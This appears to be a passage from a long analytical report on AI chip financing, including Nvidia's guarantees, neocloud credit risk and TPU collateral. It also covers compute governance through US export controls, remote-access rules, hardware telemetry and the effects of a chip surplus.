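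SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, has such an agreement for up to 40,000 GB300s, worth $4.88 billion over six years, or an average minimum of about $2.32 per GPU-hour. If SharonAI had no customers and Nvidia could resell the computing for only $1.50 per GPU-hour, Nvidia would lose about $290 million a year. Selling it for work outside AI would bring in even less. SharonAI's lenders are therefore protected by a price based on AI demand even if that demand disappears, provided that Nvidia can pay.

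Nvidia's own accounts broadly confirm the arrangement. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) lists $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements", under which it has promised to buy computing from cloud companies that buy its systems. Those companies can stop supplying Nvidia whenever someone else offers better terms, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. AMD has offered neoclouds a similar deal since 2025.

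### Nvidia's promise on resale value

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors with six financial companies, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Nvidia said the partnerships were still "subject to definitive agreements". Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes the likely structure, in which an investment company buys the chips, leases them to an AI company and repays investors from the rent. Some investors accept the first losses in return for a higher yield, so that pension funds and insurers can hold the safer part of the debt.

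Nvidia may support some of these deals by guaranteeing part of the chips' residual value, which is what they are expected to be worth at the end of a lease. Nvidia says it will consider support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", project by project. The law firm Pinsent Masons instead describes the guarantee as a promise that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value.

The form of Nvidia's guarantee could make a large difference. Suppose chips cost $100 million and investors expect them to be worth $40 million when the lease ends, but they sell for $30 million. If Nvidia had guaranteed a minimum value of 25% of the cost, it would pay nothing. If it had guaranteed the expected value, with its payment capped at 25% of the cost, it would pay the missing $10 million. If the chips turned out to be worthless, Nvidia would pay $25 million under either guarantee, and investors would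 get $15 million less than they had expected.

Nvidia's wording sets a maximum and doesn't commit the company to supporting every deal. The wording doesn't define "opportunity", which could mean the chips or a whole project. Until Nvidia signs contracts and publishes their terms, lenders can't assume that every GPU has a guaranteed minimum price. Pinsent Masons also warns that Nvidia's promise would be to the investors, so a company leasing the chips should not expect to claim under it.

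### The $105 billion guarantee does not cover chips

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, says Nvidia had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion before it settled on $105 billion.

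According to its quarterly report, Nvidia has agreed to guarantee defined parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion. The payments are for buildings with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as each lease begins, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and the amount covered declines over each lease. The guarantee ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

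If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia might not have to pay the full amount. According to INDmoney's summary of an earlier filing, Nvidia could take over the lease, look for another tenant or start a sale. It would then generally pay the difference between the guaranteed value and what the property brought in. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth least if OpenAI were insolvent.

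The contract protects the value of the data centre and its power connections, so a company that lends against the GPUs inside would need separate protection. It is formally a "residual value guaranty", according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, which makes it easy to confuse with the support for chips announced a week earlier.

The table shows what Nvidia had promised for its customers' projects by August 2026.

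| Commitment | Maximum, $ billion | What Nvidia may have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | 36 | Computing that neoclouds can't rent to others |
| Leases it expects to pass on | 20 | Data-centre buildings |
| Guarantees for AI cloud companies | 3.5 | Their leases, if they default |
| Ohio campus | 105 | Part of OpenAI's lease and power payments |
| Total | 164.5 | |

Only the first of these, 22% of the total, directly supports the income from chips. Adding $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies brings the total to the "more than $170 billion" in The Information's headline. By November the limit on the guarantees alone had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, but Nvidia had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

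### Whether "fungible" chips are safer collateral

Nvidia justifies its support by saying that its systems are "flexible and fungible". It argues that if one customer leaves, another customer, cloud company or operator can use them, and that this large market helps to protect their residual value. Apart from a mention of high-performance computing on the A100, nearly all its examples of other users and work involve AI. The users are AI companies, cloud providers, businesses and countries that are building AI services, and the work includes models for language, vision, biology and robotics.

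The argument is strong when one customer fails. In August, Nvidia (2026) told investors that neoclouds were adding capacity for start-ups, businesses and governments, as well as for hyperscalers that needed more than they had built. It expected neoclouds to have eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about three a year earlier. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, estimated that the leading AI laboratories would provide about 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. Their share of demand is probably higher, because they also rent from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

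The argument is much weaker if AI demand falls everywhere, because the other users would need fewer chips too and many owners would be looking for customers at once. If only start-ups lost their funding, businesses and governments might still rent some of the chips, but probably at lower prices.

A fall in AI demand would also hurt Nvidia, whose promises the lenders rely on. INDmoney calls this wrong-way risk, meaning the collateral loses value just as the guarantor becomes less able to pay. Nvidia earned 93% of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to October ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion). In July it also held about $94 billion of shares in other companies, including AI developers whose value would probably fall at the same time.

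But Nvidia could survive a large fall in sales. If its data-centre revenue halved and its profit margin on each sale stayed the same, it would still make an operating profit of about $37 billion a quarter. Its guarantees would also come due over many years, so it could probably meet them in a moderate downturn, when lenders to neoclouds would find them most useful.

Nvidia's promises to its suppliers are a greater danger. By July it had committed $279 billion to future supplies, mostly memory and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Nvidia can cancel or postpone some of its supply orders, but in a severe downturn it might still have to pay for parts it couldn't sell while neoclouds asked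 it to rent their unused clusters.

### CoreWeave in October 2026

Investors' confidence in neoclouds fell sharply in October. On 13 October a venture capitalist posted a chart showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% the next day, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*. Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily to build data centres, lost 8.8%. Shares in the equipment suppliers Dell and AMD fell 11.3% and 5.7%.

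The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached about 10% of the insured amount a year. BNN Bloomberg reported that this implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. That estimate depends on how much bondholders would recover after a default, and 63% is consistent with their recovering about half of their money. If they recovered nothing, the same insurance price would imply only a 39% chance. Insurers also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true probability may be lower than either figure.

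Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees that the company's contracts more than covered its debts. CoreWeave had $104 billion of contracted future revenue in June, much of it from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and about $50 billion of debt in October. But it still has to build and run much of the capacity before it can collect that revenue. Analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion in 2026 on revenue of nearly $13 billion.

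The flexibility of CoreWeave's GPUs did little to protect its ordinary bondholders, because CoreWeave had already pledged many of those GPUs to other lenders. Those lenders held $18.8 billion of its debt, according to a figure McNulty published in May. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, they would have the first claim on the chips and customer contracts securing their loans, and the ordinary bondholders would share what was left.

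The fall in confidence also increased the pressure on Nvidia. *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud, after Firmus tried and failed to sell shares to the public. Nvidia had already promised Firmus a minimum income for a large cluster in Indonesia. A supplier that has made such a commitment may find it cheaper to put in more money than to let the customer fail, so its risk can grow just as other investors withdraw.

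Nvidia became more cautious in November. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said it was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports her saying that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. She called this a clarification of existing terms, but a neocloud whose plans depend on Nvidia's help now has less reason to count on it.

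### Who would lose on TPUs and Trainium

Google and Amazon can pay for their specialised chips, TPUs and Trainium, from general income or by borrowing against the whole company. They therefore have little need for lenders who would accept the chips as collateral, and the lack of outside buyers matters little to them. If the chips fail to earn back their cost, the loss falls mainly on their shareholders.

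This changes as Google supplies more TPUs to other companies. If a customer rents TPUs, Google is left with the chips when the contract ends, whereas a customer that buys them takes on that risk, as Anthropic has done with its 400,000 Ironwood chips. Google can also take on part of the risk of a project that someone else owns. McNulty reports that Google guarantees lease payments in a $50 billion data-centre deal between Anthropic and the neocloud Fluidstack. Lenders to such a project can rely on Google's credit, much as SharonAI's lenders rely on Nvidia's.

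The lower price of TPUs gives lenders some protection. At the earlier purchase prices, TPUs would cost $67 million for the same AI capacity as $100 million of GB200s. Under the earlier loan terms, the debt left after two years would be about $32 million for the TPUs and $48 million for the GB200s. The table uses the earlier illustrative salvage values to show what a lender would lose if AI demand vanished after two years.

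| $ million | GPUs | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Debt left after two years | 48 | 32 |
| Loss if GPUs sell for 25 and TPUs for 5 | 23 | 27 |
| Loss if many owners sell, and GPUs fetch only 10 | 38 | 27 |

TPUs are therefore not clearly worse collateral than GPUs in a general collapse of AI demand, but they are worse if only the borrower fails, because few companies besides Google could take over a TPU cluster. A lender would have good reason to ask Google to guarantee the rent or promise to buy the chips back.

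### Depending on one supplier

Support from a chipmaker usually comes with an obligation to use its chips. In return for Nvidia's guarantee, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. When Nvidia (2026) announced the deal, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the systems there could be "upgraded repeatedly with each new generation". If OpenAI replaced them every five or six years, it would buy three or four generations of equipment during its 20-year lease.

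According to INDmoney, Nvidia expects to sell $150–200 billion of equipment per generation for the first part of the Ohio site. OpenAI had earlier saved an estimated 30% on Nvidia's chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs. The same discount in Ohio would be worth $45–60 billion per generation. But OpenAI will find the threat harder to make there, because it has agreed not to use other companies' chips at the site. It can still buy them for other sites, which should preserve some of its bargaining power.

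The guarantee may still be a good bargain for OpenAI, which might not have found a developer for such a large site without it. The arrangement benefits Nvidia by keeping customers from moving to TPUs. Nishball and colleagues write that Nvidia wants to support neoclouds partly because the hyperscalers, its largest customers, are developing chips that compete with its own.

Anthropic faces a different conflict of interest with Google, which supplies it with TPUs, owns part of it and sells rival AI models. If computing power became scarce, Google would have to choose between its own models and its customers' needs. If demand fell, Google might first cut spending on its TPU business for outside customers and the software that supports it. Anthropic can reduce this risk by also using Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, but it then has to pay engineers to make its models run well on three kinds of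 chip.

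## How chip rules treat GPUs and specialised chips

Dependence on a few suppliers is a problem for AI companies, but it helps governments that want to steer AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are hard to hide, and their owners can keep other people from using them. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds, and only a few companies can make the chips. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.

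These arguments apply to AI chips in general. But a GPU that Nvidia sells to a buyer abroad is harder to govern in some ways, and easier in others, than a TPU that stays in Google's data centres.

### Finding, withholding and counting chips

*Detection* of data centres works about equally well for GPUs and specialised chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and a TPU cluster on that scale also needs a large site and a strong power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Specialised chips are harder to trace individually. GPU sales produce invoices, customs forms and resale adverts, while a chip that its designer keeps for its own use goes from the factory to the designer without a sale that an official could trace. The American government can ask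 a single company, Google, where its TPUs are, but other governments would find that harder.

*Withholding access* is easier with captive chips. Google can refuse or disconnect a customer, whereas Nvidia has little control over a GPU after selling it. This difference is shrinking as Google sells TPUs outright, although buyers such as Anthropic still need Google's compiler. If a government wants to restrain Google itself, there is no separate supplier to cut it off.

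Computing power is easier to count for GPUs than for specialised chips. Nvidia publishes the speeds of its GPUs, and the same few models are used everywhere. Google also publishes the speeds of its TPUs, but outsiders have to estimate how many it has.

*Concentration* in manufacturing is similar for GPUs and specialised chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips of both kinds, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chip design is less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but each company that designs its own AI chip adds another designer for governments to monitor.

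### What the American measure counts

The United States controls exports of AI chips through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' specifications. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres.

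The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the limits for data-centre chips, based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A chip falls into the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The second category covers somewhat weaker chips, with a TPP of 2,400–4,800 and a density of 1.6–5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2–5.92.

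The table applies the formula to 16-bit arithmetic, excluding the doubled rates for matrices with many zeros.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Area, mm² | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| Ironwood TPU | 2,307 | 36,912 | Not published | Over 10 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 330 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |

Google doesn't publish Ironwood's area. But its performance density would be nearly 11 even if it had four pieces of silicon of about 858 square millimetres each, the largest size that current machines can print. Ironwood also exceeds the TPP limit, regardless of its area.

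The density limit stops companies from avoiding the rule with smaller chips. A quarter-size H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The rule puts it in the stricter category too, because a buyer could connect four of them to get much the same computing power as one H100.

Neither measure accounts for programmability. Ironwood scores more than twice as high as the H100, although it runs a much narrower range of programs well. The regulation lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and application-specific chips and applies the same formula to all of them.

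The oddest results come from chips at the two ends of the scale. Taalas's HC1, which has one small model built into its circuits, produces 17,000 tokens a second, which takes roughly 270 trillion operations. If these count as 8-bit operations, its TPP is a little over 2,000. The RTX 3080, a gaming card that can train small models, scores only about 1,900, even though the HC1 can't train any model. At the other end, AMD's planned MI430X should do more than 200 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 64 gives a TPP of more than 12,800 from scientific arithmetic alone, so a chip with that speed and no AI circuits would still be well over the limit.

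*A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, checked more than 900 AI chip products against the criteria and found that the criteria also cover some CPUs. CPUs are the most general-purpose chips in a data centre, but some now have their own matrix units.

This is partly intentional. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives its purpose as slowing the development of advanced weapons, including weapons developed with supercomputing as well as AI. So a fast simulation chip is a legitimate target, even if most of its users study the climate. Speed is also much easier to check than programmability, which depends partly on software that a company can change after the sale.

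### Why gaming cards needed their own treatment

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, also tested how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but the same peak speed for AI arithmetic. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test, as National Law Review explains, and added a test of performance density. The bureau said some chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI, according to Export Compliance Daily. DeepSeek confirmed this by training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

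Without the link-speed test, fast gaming cards became hard to distinguish from chips suited to training large models. Nvidia puts matrix units in its gaming cards, mainly to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so the RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100. Neither TPP nor density measures the small memory and slow links that make gaming cards poor at training large models.

The regulation deals with this by setting looser rules for chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. If such a chip has a TPP below 4,800, the rule doesn't apply, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the exporter can apply for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which requires notifying the government before shipping to China. Nvidia also made a slower version of the RTX 4090 for Chinese gamers, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

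A test based on design and marketing leaves a gap, because a company can put gaming cards in a data centre, as many small AI companies have done. But a rule based on speed alone would have required a licence to send an ordinary gaming computer to many countries. TPUs don't raise this difficulty because they aren't used for gaming.

### The rules in December 2026

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the change formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The new rule returns to a list of countries that includes China and Russia, and adds five where the US government sees a risk of diversion. The table summarises the main American rules, using "Chinese company" to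 include any subsidiary whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip, from the US to China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Faster data-centre chip to China | Licence, normally refused |
| Data-centre chip to a Chinese company elsewhere | Licence, normally refused |
| Data-centre chip to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US |
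| Chip for a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP | Licence |
| Gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more, to China | Advance notice |
| Gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 | No licence under these limits |

The *H200-class* rule, which dates from January, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Federal Register (2026). Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while the B200 exceeds them, at 36,000 and 8,000. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers.

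The January rule favours chips sold on the open market over chips that their makers keep to use or rent out. A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. Google's Trillium TPU, with a TPP of about 14,700, is slow enough to qualify. But Google has mostly rented out its Trillium chips or used them itself, so its allowance could be close to zero.

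The rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have caused confusion. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that these subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips wherever they were located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let some buy Blackwell GPUs without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

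The main addition in November is control of remote access. Until then, the United States could stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but generally not from renting one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to official opinions from 2009 and 2014, which held that cloud computing was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as bringing controls on remote use closer to those on shipments.

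The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, 325 Ironwood TPUs or 214 B300s. Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $18 million at October's average price. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours, so 760 of those chips could do the same work in about five months. The limit therefore allows a good deal of training, though it rules out the largest projects. It covers linked data centres as well as single ones, which makes it harder for a provider to split a customer's work between sites.

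The new rule also applies to chips after the first sale. For example, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia may need a licence to switch from local customers to a large Chinese one. Centres that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the limit and on how companies must add up linked sites, so both may change.

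Chip factories have had separate duties since 2025. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised designer certifies its speed, or the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The November rule leaves designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome this presumption. These duties matter most for specialised chips, because a company that designs chips for its own use may never sell them, and the factory is then the only outside company that knows how many exist.

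### Telling AI from other work on the same chip

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt non-AI computing and small-scale AI from chip rules. This is fairly easy with TPUs, which are used for AI apart from a few research projects, such as Lewis and colleagues' quantum simulations. A limit on TPUs therefore affects few other people, while a limit on GPUs also affects film studios, engineers and scientists. For example, a university in Brazil that wants H100s for climate research needs the same licence as a company that wants them for a chatbot.

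A government could instead exempt particular uses, but then someone has to check how the chips are used. The November rule seems to require such checks in at least one case, since Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see.

The owner of a data centre usually knows more than an inspector because it can see how much power a job uses, how many chips it occupies and how much data they exchange. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them, but some large simulations produce much the same pattern. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring customers' work more closely would threaten their privacy and trade secrets.

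The problem is harder still if the owner might be lying. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to tell from outside whether a GPU is busy. The GPU's own records aren't enough, because someone with full control of the server can reset or forge its activity counters. The H100 has no sealed log of its use, and researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas that processors provide for sensitive software.

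The researchers give the GPU a task and time the answer. A checker sends tasks at intervals, each based on fresh random numbers so that the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. If the GPU is secretly doing other work, the task has to share its circuits and memory, and the answer comes late. The checker averages the times over many rounds and compares the average with a set limit. The researchers used four kinds of task.

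| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Guess numbers until one satisfies a rule, as in cryptocurrency mining | Many cores at once, and memory |
| Do a long chain of steps, each of which needs the last result | Uninterrupted work over time |
| Multiply large random matrices | Matrix units |
| Process data stored in the GPU's memory | Whether the data are really there |

They ran these tasks alongside realistic work, including a language model answering questions, and found that changes in timing and memory speed revealed patterns of use. They present the measurements as rough indicators, not as proof of what a GPU is doing. The mining-style task is less efficient than matrix multiplication and uses considerable power, so frequent checks with it would cost the owner money.

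The paper's summary of its findings gives no error rate, which an inspector would need. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 clusters and 10 are breaking the rules. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag nine violators and about 50 compliant clusters. An inspector could use such a test to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for switching a cluster off.

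These tests are also better at detecting that a GPU is busy than at identifying what it is doing. The matrix task comes closest to identifying the work. Monfared and colleagues cite research showing that matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models, so heavy hidden use of the matrix units suggests AI. But scientists who use the Ozaki method also keep those units busy, so heavy use will become a less reliable sign of AI as more laboratories adopt the method.

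An inspector might learn more from a TPU's software. The compiler plans each run in advance, so a data centre could keep the compiled program as a record of the chip's instructions. But Google would be keeping the records of its own chips, so the inspector would need a way to check that they were complete.

### Lighter rules for chips that only run models

To limit the burden on ordinary users, regulators could require licences and monitoring for chips that can train large models, and apply lighter rules, or none, to chips that can only run finished models.

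The case for this starts from the difference between training a model and using it. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have to regulate the development of the most powerful models, because once a model exists, people can copy it and run it on relatively few, hard-to-find chips. Training is easier to detect because it takes far more computing in one place. On this view, strict rules for every chip that runs models would inconvenience many harmless users and still miss some dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues also expect smartphone AI chips to be unsuited to training or running the most powerful models.

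The HC1 is the clearest candidate because its owner can't load another model. A government could examine the built-in model once and approve every copy of the chip. It would also have to consider the adapters that let owners adjust the model's behaviour, since an owner could use them to weaken the model's safeguards. Most other chips for running models are harder to classify. Groq's LPU can run many models, and Etched has already widened the range of model designs its chips support.

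For such chips, training a model often differs from running it only in degree. Training uses the same kind of matrix multiplication, plus a second pass that works out how to change each weight. It also takes more memory: a common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, before counting intermediate results, while running the model may take only one. A model with 70 billion weights would therefore fill about 2,240 LPUs in training, compared with 140 in use. Training on LPUs would be slow and expensive and would require a lot of software work, but a country that couldn't buy other chips might try it.

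Companies now also run models as part of training them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Chips that only run models can produce those attempts while a smaller number of GPUs update the weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that rules based on the size of a model's initial training missed some of the first models developed this way, which were among the most capable available. A rule that exempted chips for running models could miss much of this training too.

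American policy has already moved away from limits that accidentally restricted chips for training more tightly than chips for running models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just inside the 2023 limits. Its arithmetic was slow for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was very good at running models. But in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The January 2026 rule then added memory speed to the limits for chips that might qualify for sale there. Officials had evidently decided that a rival's ability to run models mattered, as well as its ability to train dangerous new ones.

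A lighter rule would be hardest to reconcile with a general halt to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to stop the development and use of dangerous systems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. They also want researchers to study which computing hardware governments would need to monitor after a halt began. A chip fixed to a small, approved model might be safe to leave running, but a stock of chips that could run any model would be a serious weakness, because anyone who stole a banned model could run it on them immediately.

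The proposal would also affect what chips are worth. If exporters could freely sell specialised chips for running models but needed licences to sell GPUs, the specialised chips would have more legal buyers in some countries. A lender would then have to weigh the GPU's wider range of uses against its smaller legal market.

Ball would rather regulate companies than models, because there are few advanced developers and their models change almost weekly. Such rules could cover everything a developer does, whether it uses GPUs, TPUs or chips that only run models. They would work well for Google, which designs its chips, owns its data centres and trains its models. They would do less about an unknown buyer who acquires a few thousand GPUs, so governments would still need rules on the chips themselves.

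## What a surplus of chips would mean for governments

If AI demand fell, more chips would go to the buyers that governments know least about. During a shortage, most new accelerators go straight from their makers to a few large companies, and officials know roughly where those companies' data centres are. During a surplus, failing companies would also sell chips in smaller lots, at low prices and through dealers. Governments own AI chips too. A law or treaty that limits AI could itself leave many chips idle.

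### From a failed neocloud to a new user

Suppose a neocloud in Texas owns 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers and defaults on its loan. The lender seizes the servers, fails to find another tenant and sells them to a broker. The broker splits them into lots, and some lots are resold before anyone switches the chips on.

| Stage | Who has records | What the records may miss |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Server maker and neocloud | Every later owner |
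| Default | Lender | GPUs that the neocloud swapped during repairs |
| Sale to a broker | Lender or bankruptcy court | The eventual user |
| Resale in smaller lots | Each dealer | What the next dealer does |
| New use | New owner, perhaps its landlord | Where the chips came from |

Repairs alone could make the neocloud's paperwork inaccurate. If about 9% of GPUs fail each year, as Meta's records suggest, a quarter of the originals would fail within three years. If the neocloud replaced them, the serial numbers on its first invoice would no longer match a quarter of its chips, and an auditor who found that many mismatches could easily overlook a theft.

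American law requires a lender to sell seized equipment in a commercially reasonable way, and a bankruptcy court looks for a good price for the creditors. Neither is responsible for finding out who will use the chips. A sale between two American companies generally needs no export licence, unless the seller has reason to think the buyer will break the export rules. Once someone sends the chips abroad, the rules apply to a used H100 just as they do to a new one. They still apply after the chip has left the US, so an owner in Malaysia may need a licence to sell to a neighbour.

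The US government has had little ability to track exported chips. TechSpot reported in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no information about where they were. Dorsey (2026) repeated the complaint in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

Smugglers have already exploited these gaps with new chips. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that a Texas company had pleaded guilty after using false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range that is wide because records are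 poor.

Whether a surplus would increase smuggling depends on where demand falls. A smuggler earns the difference between the price in China and the price elsewhere, minus costs, and risks being caught. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, cites analysts who call Chinese demand for AI chips "insatiable" and expect the black market to keep supplying it. If a credit crisis forced American neoclouds to sell while Chinese companies remained short of chips, the price difference would grow. If AI demand fell in China as well, there would be fewer buyers for smuggled H100s.

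### Why a used TPU is easier to control

Eight-GPU H100 servers would be the easiest surplus to resell and the hardest to track, because they fit ordinary racks and a new owner can download the software. Far fewer buildings can house a GB200 rack.

A TPU's new owner would still depend on Google's software, so Google could refuse to support a buyer it didn't trust. However, software already installed might keep working for some time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet already tracks the location of TPUs in its data centres.

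Export officials might therefore welcome the dependence on Google that worries lenders. But Google holds the control, so a government would have to rely on the company's records and its willingness to turn away a paying customer. No law clearly requires Google to check the second or third owner of a TPU it has sold.

### How falling rents widen access to training

Cheap chips would also help people who don't buy them. Scher and colleagues use two limits for training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. They calculate that one H100 using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed would take 11,691 days to reach the upper limit. That is about 281,000 GPU-hours.

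DeepSeek's training of its V3 model suggests a higher figure. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 933,000 GPU-hours for each 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The table shows the cost of the same amount of training at both rates.

| H100 rent per hour | Basis | Cost at 281,000 hours | Cost at 933,000 hours |
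|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | Average in October 2026 | $769,000 | $2.6 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $477,000 | $1.6 million |
| $0.49 | Running costs in leased space | $137,000 | $457,000 |
| $0.23 | Running costs in the owner's building | $65,000 | $215,000 |

If rents fell from $2.74 to 23 cents, training would cost about a twelfth as much. Better algorithms also make training cheaper, and the two effects multiply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the fall in rents would cut the cost of training by as much as a little over two years of better algorithms.

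A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is well behind the best ones. The cost of a run a hundred times larger would fall from $77–256 million to $6.5–22 million, which many governments and start-ups could afford. But the run would need 10,000 well-connected H100s for at least four months, and the cluster's owner would know that it had a very large customer. Training also takes data and skilled people, and a slump would lower the price of chips because fewer organisations wanted to use them. Lower rents therefore matter most for small and medium runs, which officials find hardest to notice.

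Falling resale prices would also complicate the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, which would require inspectors for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They chose this limit partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. At the $2,100–7,100 each that demand from scientific work might support, 16 would cost $34,000–114,000. Many more small companies and hobbyists could then own a cluster near the limit, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

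### When a limit on AI causes the surplus

So far the surplus has come from the market, but governments or AI companies could also cause it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the most detailed example. The United States and China would lead it, and each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

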